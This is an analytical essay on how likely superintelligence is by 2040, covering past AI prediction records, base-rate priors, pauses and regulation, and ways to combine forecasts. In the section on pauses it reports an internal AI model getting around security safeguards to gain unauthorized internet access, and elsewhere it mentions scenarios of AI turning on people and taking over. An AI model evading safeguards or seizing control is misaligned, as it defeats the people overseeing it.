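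In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 computers would fool 30% of judges in a short typed conversation. Language models have since beaten that mark, roughly 25 years late. Other pioneers' forecasts were further off. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which founded the field of AI, hoped for a significant advance on some of its central problems in one summer. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

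*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The experts contradicted one another, and their dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Predictions most often put AI 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the old joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

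Experts may be bad at long-range AI forecasts because they get so few chances to learn from their results. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether she was right, but someone who forecasts AI 20 years ahead may find out only once in a career.

The study is a good reason to give little weight to an expert's unsupported opinion that AI is 20 years off. It is weaker evidence against the shortest forecasts of 2026. Cotra's median in 2020 was 30 years away, whereas Lifland and colleagues now expect a SAR in 2027. The expected wait has fallen by far more than the number of years that have passed, which wouldn't happen if everyone were still just saying "in 20 years". The new forecasts may also be wrong, but that would be clear by the start of 2028.

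Kurzweil has made more dated predictions than any other singularitarian. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as correct. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong rated only about four in ten of his 1999 predictions for 2009 as true or mostly true, and about a quarter of those for 2019. Many of the failures were about people's habits more than about what machines could do. Kurzweil expected people to dictate most of their text by 2009, but most still type even though speech recognition now works very well. His record is therefore better evidence for the capability reading of "superintelligence by 2040" than for the use reading. His best-known prediction, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, looks safe unless he insists on a very strict test.

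Skeptics were sometimes right in those decades. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in the 1960s that the AI programs of the time would soon stall, and they did. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined his criticism, Kurzweil's predictions, the Dartmouth proposal and two other cases. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgment.

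### The 2022 tournament

Researchers have had better data since 2022, because forecasters gave probabilities for events whose outcomes are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the first 38 of 172 questions from a tournament of 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Four of the results concerned what AI could do.

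| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

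Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. How much this should count against the superforecasters depends on whether the four results are independent. If they were, multiplying the probabilities would favor the experts' forecasts by about 65 to one. But anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four. Counting the results as a single surprise favors the experts by only about 2.5 to one, which seems closer to the truth.

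The forecasters were too pessimistic about some technologies but too optimistic about carbon capture. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 320,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 600,000 tons. The actual figure was about 10,000. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical participant did worse than a formula that continued the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the medians didn't clearly beat the formula.

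Both sides of the argument about 2040 extend a past trend, so the success of trend-following doesn't show which side is right. Singularitarians extend the rise in AI systems' abilities, and economists extend 2% growth. Both trends have continued so far, but they can't both continue forever if AI ends up doing most of the economy's work.

### Todd's scoring and the grading of *AI 2027*

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd includes his own forecasts, some of which he made for the LEAP panel in August 2025.

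| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
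| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher, December 2024: about 2054 | 2026 |

Todd forecast faster progress than most of the panel but still underestimated it on the first two measures. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of the last kind by the end of 2027. He blames his errors partly on not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

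Company leaders erred in the other direction, but by less than their critics suppose. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would take six months took six to 18. If what Amodei predicted in early 2025 for 2026 or 2027 took three times as long, it would arrive by about 2034 at the latest. The same factor would move Altman's date for AGI to the late 2030s. But the rule comes from short forecasts, and harder goals could be delayed much longer. Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 was wrong, and nobody can yet measure by how much.

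Todd's results also have a weakness that more careful scoring wouldn't fix. AI beat expectations over the period, so anyone who leaned toward fast progress would have scored well, whether from skill or temperament. Forecasters with that leaning did worse when progress was slower. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, to rise from 72% to 88% by the end of the year, but it reached only 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* calls the shortfall puzzling, since different models had together solved 87% of the problems. Open Philanthropy found no bias in either direction in forecasts on an earlier set of Metaculus questions about AI, though those forecasts only narrowly beat chance.

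*AI 2027* is a harder test because its forecasters published a detailed scenario in April 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI helped with research less than predicted, and the score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. The 65% figure depends on how the group averaged the results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so counting every prediction equally raises the mean to 75%.

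By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Todd notes that Anthropic's revenue had passed that of the scenario's fictional leading company, at about $65 billion in September against $38 billion. The METR report then put AI's effect on research ahead of the scenario's schedule too.

Errors of this size matter little for whether superintelligence arrives by 2040. *AI 2027* predicts it 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace it would take 51 months, until mid-2029. It would arrive after 2040 only if progress averaged less than about 17% of the predicted pace. This assumes that the later steps are no harder than in the scenario, and the grading tests only the early ones. Williams points out that Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, written in 2021 about the years to 2026, has also held up surprisingly well.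 He wrote it before ChatGPT existed, so it is better evidence of skill than a correct guess about the next few months would be.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, has a more mixed record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall behind.

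### What benchmark forecasts show about 2040

Someone who underestimated AI's test scores for four years probably has a poor sense of how fast AI improves, so her forecast for AGI deserves less weight. But predicting the scores correctly doesn't show that a forecaster knows what will happen next. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the questions settled so far and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, and the most accurate quarter did not lean clearly toward either camp on those risks.

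There is a good reason for the gap. A forecaster can predict a benchmark score from the current score and how quickly AI has mastered similar tests. Predicting the three feats also requires a view on whether skill at testable work carries over to other work, and whether a highly intelligent machine would still have to wait for experiments. No forecasts on those two questions can be checked yet.

The forecasts of economic effects that have come due favor the economists. Todd, like most forecasters, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and that was correct. So each camp has been right about the subject it studies most closely. A forecaster who defers to each camp on its own subject would expect capability to arrive sooner than economists think and to spread more slowly than singularitarians think.

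### Laplace's rule

Base-rate forecasting starts from how often something has happened in comparable cases. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied it to AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only a yearly note saying how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI did not exist yet, and he asked how likely that person should think AGI is in the years ahead.

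The simplest answer uses a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose each year brings the same unknown chance of success, and every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start. After n failures in a row, the chance of another failure is (n + 1)/(n + 2). From 1957 to 2026 there were 70 years without AGI, so the chance of failing again in 2027 is 71/72. The chance of failing in all 14 years to the end of 2040 is

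71/72 × 72/73 × … × 84/85 = 71/85

because everything in between cancels. The chance of success is the remaining 14/85, or about 16%.

This figure hardly changes if each trial is a month or two years instead of one. But the rule has an absurd starting point. It gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, although ambitious projects almost never succeed so fast. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a lower figure. If the chance on the first trial is 1/N, the chance of success in the next m trials after n failures becomes

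m / (N + n + m − 1)

With N = 2, this is Laplace's rule.

Davidson estimated N from several kinds of comparable cases. He listed 11 successes of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years, but lowered the implied odds because he had picked only successes. Technologies that transform work and society have been so rare that the yearly chance of one should be below about 1 in 130. A famous mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. He settled on 1 in 300, with 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 as reasonable alternatives, and called all these comparisons weak. For 2040, N = 300 gives 14/383, or about 4%, while N = 100 gives about 8% and N = 1,000 about 1%.

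So the low number comes from the starting assumption, not from AI's long history of failure. Seventy years of failure reduce the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370 when N = 300. The argument that AGI is unlikely by 2040 because 70 years of trying have failed overstates how much evidence those years provide.

### Counting researchers and computing power

A year of AI research in 2026 involves far more people and chips than a year in the 1960s, so Davidson also tried counting research effort instead of years. In one version, each 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI is a trial. Measured by published papers, AI research has grown by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general, so each calendar year counts as about 2.5 years of research growing at the general rate. That makes 175 failures so far and 35 more trials by 2040, and the chance with N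 = 300 rises to 35/509, or 7%.

In another version, the trials are increases in the computing power behind the largest training run. Davidson's central assumption is that five doublings of computing power are worth one doubling of research, so 300 ordinary years correspond to about 91 doublings of computing power. The computing power of the largest run had doubled about 59 times by 2020, starting from what a dollar could buy in 1956. Growth of 4.5-fold a year since then adds 13 doublings, and Forethought's limit of another 10,000-fold increase allows about 13 more. The chance of AGI by 2040 is then 13/175, or 7% again.

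| What counts as a trial | Davidson's central estimate for 2021–36 | The same method for 2027–40 |
|---|---|---|
| A year, by Laplace's rule | 20% | 16% |
| A year, with N = 300 | 4% | 4% |
| 1% more research | 8% | 7% |
| More computing power | 15% | 7%, or 10% with a late start |

Davidson's 15% is higher partly because he allowed for training runs costing $100 billion by 2036, and partly because he gave half the weight to a late start, which ignores failures from the years when computers were too weak to have a chance. If counting begins with the first training runs large enough to run a brain-sized program for two weeks, there have been only about 21 failed doublings, and the chance by 2040 is about 10%.

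A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the method useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" of AGI would be. Davidson agrees that research isn't really a series of independent trials. He tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after about 50 years its estimate of the yearly chance of success was within a factor of two of the simpler model's. The estimates are this close only if we don't know how many steps remain.

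That ignorance is the method's largest gap, and evidence of recent progress partly fills it. The person in isolation hasn't heard that AI writes most of Anthropic's code or helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose a forecaster starts from 10% and thinks that systems as good as those of 2026 would exist by now in 80% of the worlds where AGI arrives by 2040, but in only 10% of the worlds where it doesn't. Her estimate should rise to 47%. If she started from 4%, it would rise to 25%, and from 16% it would rise to 60%. If she thinks such systems would exist in 40% of the worlds without AGI, because success at testable work is a poor guide to success at other work, her 10% rises only to 18%. The disagreement about how strongly today's systems count as evidence matters more than the choice between years, researchers and chips. All these figures are for AGI, not for the three feats.

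### Whether forecasters shorten their timelines too readily

Tadepalli calls people's reactions to the METR report "suspiciously asymmetric" and thinks people are revising their beliefs too quickly. He mentions some who posted that reading it made them feel physically ill. Their distress is understandable if the report is right, but it doesn't make the report more likely to be right.

Under probability theory, it is an error to update on one result but not on its opposite. Suppose that before the report a forecaster gave a SAR in 2027 a 40% chance. She thought there was a 30% chance that METR would find a large acceleration, in which case she would go up to 70%. Then she should also have been prepared to drop to 27%, rather than stay at 40%, if METR found none, since 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 27% is about 40%.

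The revisions partly show whether forecasters overreact or underreact to news, because people who overreact tend to reverse themselves later, while people who underreact keep moving in the same direction. Cotra's dates moved steadily earlier, and Todd's scoring shows most forecasters lagging behind events, which both suggest underreaction. The AI Futures Project's timelines lengthened during 2025 and shortened in 2026, so it may swing too far each time. In August 2026 Lifland's median date for an automated coder was January 2030, and he left a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. In November he and his colleagues all expected even a SAR to arrive in 2027. That is a very large change in three months, and one report was the main reason for it.

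Mowshowitz thinks the same revisions were overdue. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace, and that anyone who believed them "should have made a lot of these updates months ago". He also worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. Both complaints can be right, since someone who ignored months of evidence may overreact to the next piece. For a 2040 forecast, the slow drift toward earlier dates since 2020 matters more than November's jump, because the drift draws on many measurements from several companies.

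### Whether skeptics move the goalposts

Singularitarians complain that whenever AI passes a test, skeptics say the test never mattered. Sometimes the skeptics are justified. Many people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play excellent chess. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without it, the right conclusion was that chess was a bad test of general intelligence. But a skeptic who keeps discarding tests should also notice how many AI has passed, and raise her estimate of the chance of superintelligence at least a little each time.

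Predictions that AI will fail at something are easier to judge. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of advance in mathematics that came the following year. Todd reports that Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Marcus was wrong about theorem proving, though he can fairly say that it isn't general intelligence.

Williams, who leans toward skepticism, concedes that the forecasting record on capabilities seems to favor the singularitarians. He still doubts that superintelligence will come as soon or do as much as they expect, partly because transformations on that scale are so rare. Skeptics who held this view before the latest results haven't changed their criteria, and neither have economists who said all along that output would lag behind capability. Singularitarians also change their criteria after the fact, for example when they predict AGI by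 a certain year and then, once that year arrives, claim that an existing chatbot already qualifies.

Writing the test down in advance is the best protection against this. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a prominent skeptic, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) is the seventh update. The 2022 tournament also named a judge, by asking whether Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91.

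## How to arrive at a defensible probability

A single figure for superintelligence by 2040 combines three questions that need different evidence: how fast AI would advance if left alone, whether anything will stop it, and what it could do once it existed. A forecaster can answer them separately and multiply:

P = P(arrival) × P(no halt) × P(ability)

Arrival means that, if nobody held it back, AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would come early enough to allow any further improvement the three feats require before the end of 2040. No halt means that no deliberate slowdown, war or catastrophe delays this AI past the deadline. Ability means that the resulting systems can perform all three feats by the end of 2040. On the capability reading, they then have twenty more years to finish the work.

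### Pauses and proposed limits

In the autumn of 2026 two leading companies voluntarily slowed down. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model, the stage that gives a model its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company first wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model. Smaller experiments continue and make up for part of the lost time (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*).

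Amodei calls a six-week pause very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is tiny relative to a 2040 deadline. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive at the end of 2030, a halt would have to last ten years, or about 87 six-week pauses, to make it miss that deadline.

A waiting period between models would limit self-improvement more directly. Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to develop more capable ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. If each model has to help build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, however fast the models work, and a 14-day wait allows 26. Ten generations would include about two and a half years of waiting at 90 days each, or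 less than five months at 14 days each. Even the 90-day wait wouldn't delay superintelligence past 2040 if AI took over its own research by the early 2030s.

Proposed laws go further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for slower improvement so that safety work could keep up. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law for the leading developers but rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The law would let regulators block the training or use of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei gives no values for the thresholds. Such a law might delay superintelligence by months or decades, depending on how hard the safety problems prove to be.

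OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* supports limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". A strict limit would rule out superintelligence, which is by definition much better than the best people, while still allowing AI that matches top experts. But OpenAI also says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, so it probably has a looser limit in mind.

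Governments have so far done less than the companies propose. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, wrote in August that there was no formal agreement to slow down, although the White House planned to vet the most advanced models before wide release. ETV Bharat reported in November that the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves on safety. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and says calls for restrictions are growing. Checks before release matter little on the capability reading, because a system would count even if it were never released.

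An American slowdown would slow China too, at least for a while. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese companies six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they couldn't follow the American companies closely. This dependence makes it easier for the United States to slow down without losing its lead. But if American companies stopped completely, Chinese companies would eventually pass them and carry on alone. A halt of ten years or more would therefore almost certainly need China's agreement.

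### The *AI 2040* scenario

The most detailed account of such an agreement is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) write in their announcement that it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. Companies in the scenario publish all their AI research, so rivals can see what everyone is doing and object.

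The two governments also deter each other from breaking the deal. *A short summary of ai 2040 plan a* explains that China builds its new data centers in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, each side can move to seize the other's machines, and the owner would destroy them rather than let the rival have them. This matters because companies can keep accumulating chips during a pause. Without some way to remove the new chips, a race that resumed after ten years would run much faster than the one the deal had stopped.

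The scenario is a recommendation, and its authors don't expect it to come true. They give this plan or something like it a 5–20% chance, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. In June, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that if the United States decided to seek a well-designed pause, talks with China would have a 15% chance of producing one. His estimate is more pessimistic than theirs because it already assumes that the United States decides to negotiate. But he was considering only a sudden change of policy under the present administration, not futures in which an AI disaster had frightened both governments.

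Even a successful deal might not delay superintelligence past 2040. In *AI 2040*, AI matches top experts by the mid-2030s and surpasses them just before the deadline. A forecaster who gives such a deal a 15% chance should therefore subtract fewer than 15 points from her probability of no halt, though she should subtract more for a deal without an end date. In *AI 2040*, governments could extend the pause until alignment was solved, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a ban until developers can build superintelligence safely.

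Pethokoukis judges the scenario by a rule adapted from the courts, where a jury may disregard everything a witness says if he lies about one material fact. He argues that if one key premise of a scenario is plainly absurd, readers can treat the whole scenario as absurd. He considers the economic argument weak. In the scenario, output is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33 and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, both far more extreme than any forecast in the economists' survey.

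His rule is reasonable for a story whose parts must all come true, and for policies that rely on the boom, such as a dividend for every citizen. It is too strict for estimating probabilities, because a wildly exaggerated growth rate is no reason to doubt that two governments could strike a deal. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* objects to the politics instead, saying the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside self-interest. If that is right, a long halt is less likely and superintelligence by 2040 more likely.

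### War, disaster and shortages

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there could set AI back by years without anyone intending it. Alexander also gives an even chance that, before AI becomes impossible to stop, there will be a "warning shot", an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the September 11 attacks did. Such an event would be the most likely cause of a long pause.

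A superintelligence could also cause a catastrophe itself. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on people. If a superintelligence took over in 2035, it would still exist, which would satisfy the capability reading. That outcome probably wouldn't satisfy the demonstration reading, because there might be no old patients left to treat. A forecaster has to decide in advance how to count these futures.

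Shortages of chips and electricity belong in the estimate for "arrival", because they would slow AI progress even if everyone wanted it to go faster. Counting them again in the estimate for "no halt" would lower the final probability twice for the same reason. METR found no clear bottleneck for the next year, but Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power from about 2028.

A shortage that slows the growth of computing power can cause a much longer delay than one that cuts the amount once. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company that lost 90% of it overnight but then kept growing at the old rate would fall only one year behind. Kokotajlo suggests that governments require companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and at most 20% for research. At the same growth rate, this would set back even a company that had used all of its chips for research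 by only about eight months. But if growth fell to twofold a year, the ten-million-fold increase that Forethought considers possible within about ten years would take 23 years, until around 2050.

A forecaster might put 10% on an agreement between governments that delays superintelligence past 2040, 5% on national laws or a ceiling on capability with the same effect, and 5% on a war or disaster that halts AI for many years. That leaves an 80% chance that none of these happens. These figures are guesses, but lowering that 80% to 50% would require much more confidence in a lasting international agreement than even the people proposing one have.

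### Three illustrative forecasts

The inputs in the table are invented to represent three positions, and no survey produced them.

| Forecaster | Arrival | No halt | Ability | All three feats | At least two feats | At least one feat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularitarian | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 61% | 75% | 76% |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 19% | 40% | 47% |
| Skeptic | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 4% | 13% | 22% |

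The singularitarian starts from Lifland and colleagues' estimate that TED-AI has roughly an even chance of arriving before 2028. It could arrive several years later and still be in time, so she gives timely arrival a probability of 0.9, which leaves some room for a shortage of chips or for LeCun to be right about language models. She puts the probability of no halt at 0.85 because early arrival leaves governments little time to organize, and a delay of several years would still end before 2040. Her 0.8 for ability is the hardest of the three to defend. If the feats succeed or fail independently, it requires a 93% chance of each, whereas Snodin's highest estimate of the probability that advanced nanotechnology is feasible was 70%. She would have to show that he was too cautious about the physics and chemistry.

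The middle forecaster's 0.6 for arrival is close to the 64% that Alexander's percentiles imply for AI that can do 90% of knowledge work. Beating top experts at virtually everything is harder than that, which is a reason to go lower, but Alexander published his figures before METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic, which is a reason to go higher. In giving 0.4 for ability, she assumes that a machine capable of one feat will tend to be capable of the others. If she gave curing aging 80%, atomically precise manufacturing 50% and philosophy 60%, and treated them as independent, the probability of all three would be only 24%. A machine good enough for one feat is probably better than average at the others, so the combined probability could be as high as 0.4, but with these figures it could not exceed 0.5, the probability of the least likely feat.

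The skeptic puts the chance of arrival at 30%, which is between the 18% and 47% that a 10% base rate for AGI can rise to once recent progress is counted. For ability, he gives aging 60%, atomically precise manufacturing 40% and philosophy 60%, or about 15% for all three if they are independent, as he assumes. He puts the chance of no halt at 80%, the same as the middle forecaster. If arrival is late, even a short pause could push it past the deadline, but slow progress also makes fewer people worried enough to demand a pause.

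The singularitarian's result is 17 times the skeptic's. Their figures for ability differ by a factor of 5.3, those for arrival by a factor of three, and those for no halt by a factor of less than 1.1. If the middle forecaster adopted the singularitarian's figure for ability, her 19% would double to 38%, but adopting the singularitarian's figure for arrival would raise it only to 29%. With a test as demanding as the three feats, ability matters more than arrival, although most of the public argument is about arrival. If the claim were only that AI better than top experts will exist in time, the singularitarian would give it 77%, the middle forecaster 48% and the skeptic 24%.

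The last two columns of the table give the probabilities if fewer feats suffice, assuming each forecaster gives the three feats equal chances and treats them as independent. The skeptic's 4% rises to 13% if two feats are enough and to 22% if one is. The singularitarian's figure hardly changes when the requirement drops from two feats to one, because the chances of arrival and of no halt already limit it. If the feats always succeeded or failed together, relaxing the requirement wouldn't raise anyone's number, so the true increase is probably smaller than the table shows.

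### When the factors depend on each other

Multiplying the three factors is exact if the forecaster estimates each one for the right futures. She must estimate the probability of no halt among futures in which AI would otherwise arrive in time, and the probability that AI has the required ability among futures in which it does arrive. For ability, she could easily make the mistake of estimating how likely a superintelligence would be to perform the feats in general.

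Suppose the middle forecaster thinks two kinds of world are equally likely. In the first, intelligence is easy to build and very powerful, so she gives arrival 90% and ability 70%. In the second, it is hard to build and less useful, so she gives arrival 30% and ability 10%. Her averages are 60% and 40%, the same as in the table. But when AI does arrive in time, she is probably in the first kind of world. The chance of ability given arrival is

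(0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.55

and her answer should be 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.55, or 26%, instead of 19%.

Dependence can also lower the result. Fast progress alarms people, which can make a halt more likely. Amodei gave the speed of advances since the summer of 2026 as one of his two reasons for slowing down. If the chance of no halt is 70% in the world where intelligence is easy to build and 90% in the other, the result falls from 26% to 23%. But fast progress also gives governments less time to act, so this adjustment could raise the result instead.

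### The trap of many cautious steps

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Giving Trump an even chance at each stage made his overall chance about 2%, but he won. One surprising result doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the method would have given almost any candidate a low chance. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

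The same thing can happen with superintelligence. A skeptic could list ten conditions, including enough chips, enough data, continued investment, good research taste and fast trials, and give each an 80% chance, for a product of about 11%. No single estimate looks unreasonable, but few people feel comfortable writing 97%, even when a step deserves it. They also forget how much early successes should raise their confidence in the later steps. If AI progress has already continued despite shortages of chips and data, it is more likely to continue through the next shortage.

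A long list of steps usually leaves out alternative routes as well. Narrow systems might perform the feats without any machine being better than experts at everything, and a new design might succeed after language models stall. Three broad factors reduce this problem because each can cover several routes, but they don't remove it.

A forecaster can check her estimate by looking at the ways the claim could fail. The middle forecaster's 19% leaves an 81% chance that the claim is false. Of those 81 points, 40 cover futures in which AI wouldn't have arrived in time even without a halt, 12 cover those in which something stops it, and 29 cover those in which it arrives but can't perform all the feats. If she can't explain why progress would so often fall short for another 14 years, she should raise her figure for arrival. If 29 points seem too few given that the feats include curing aging, building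 atomic factories and ending long-running philosophical disputes, she should lower her figure for ability.

### Combining forecasts

Someone who can't choose between the three positions might want to average them. The answer depends on the method.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the three probabilities | 28% |
| Average each factor, then multiply | 22% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 19% |

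The arithmetic mean is right if she thinks one of the three forecasters understands the world correctly and each is equally likely to be the one. Averaging each factor before multiplying ignores that whoever is optimistic about arrival is also optimistic about ability.

The geometric mean works with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For these three forecasts it gives

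(1.58 × 0.238 × 0.037)^(1/3) ≈ 0.24

and odds of 0.24 correspond to a probability of 0.24/1.24, or 19%. Its main advantage is that it handles new evidence consistently. Suppose a discovery doubles everyone's odds. With the geometric mean, the combined forecast comes to about 33% whether she averages before or after the discovery. With the arithmetic mean, she gets 44% if she averages first and then doubles the odds, but 38% if each forecaster updates before she averages.

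A serious weakness of the geometric mean is that one overconfident person can dominate it. If the skeptic said 0.01% instead of 4%, the geometric mean would fall from 19% to about 3%, while the arithmetic mean would fall only from 28% to 27%. Nobody knows enough about 2040 to justify 0.01%, so it is dangerous to use an average that gives such a figure that much influence.

Averaging odds has a good record on ordinary questions. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Ville Satopää and colleagues tested a version of it on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and it beat several common methods. Their version also pushes the average further from 50%, assuming that each forecaster knows something the others don't. This adjustment would lower the 19% figure, but it makes less sense for superintelligence because the three positions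 rest on different readings of mostly the same evidence. Researchers also can't tune the method for 2040 as they can for geopolitical questions, which resolve within months.

The choice of forecasters can matter as much as the choice of method. Adding a second skeptic with the same estimate as the first lowers the arithmetic mean from 28% to 22%. Weighting the singularitarian at 20%, the middle forecaster at 50% and the skeptic at 30% gives 23%. Anyone who reports an average should therefore say which forecasters it includes and why, especially if several of them rely on the same METR report.

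### Tests of a defensible number

Readers can assess a forecast for 2040 by checking whether the forecaster kept to one definition, stated the conditions her forecast depends on, gave a probability consistent with her other beliefs, and said what would change it. They can't judge the forecast by its outcome alone, because a probability can be reasonable even if the event it favors doesn't happen.

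The definition has to stay fixed from the first estimate to the last. The middle forecaster gives 48% to AI better than top experts by 2040, 40% to AI that can perform at least two of the feats, and 19% to AI that can perform all three. If she calls each of these "superintelligence by 2040", she can claim to have been right almost whatever happens. She should also say whether she means the capability reading or the demonstration reading.

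Conditions change the probability less, but people often omit them when quoting it. Assuming no halt, the middle forecaster's probability would be 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, and the singularitarian's would be 72%. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes no slowdown, so anyone who uses it has to account for the chance of one.

She can check the forecast for coherence by comparing it with others she has made. Someone who accepted Alexander's implied 64% for AI that can do 90% of knowledge work and also gave the three feats 61% would have to believe that such AI almost always leads, without a long halt, to a machine that can do all three by 2040. Someone who instead gave TED-AI an even chance of arriving before 2028 but gave the three feats 4% by 2040 would have to believe that, in at least 92% of the cases where TED-AI arrives that early, progress halts or the machines still fail at one of the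 feats. She might have a good reason to believe this, such as a proof that atomically precise manufacturing is impossible, but she would need to give it.

The most demanding test is to say in advance how specific evidence would change the forecast. Suppose the middle forecaster gives a one in three chance that a SAR will exist by the end of 2028. If it does, she will raise her probability of arrival from 0.6 to 0.8, which takes her total from 19% to 26%. If it doesn't, she will lower her probability of arrival to 0.5, which takes her total to 16%. Weighted by their chances, the two totals average 19%, which matches her current total, as it should.

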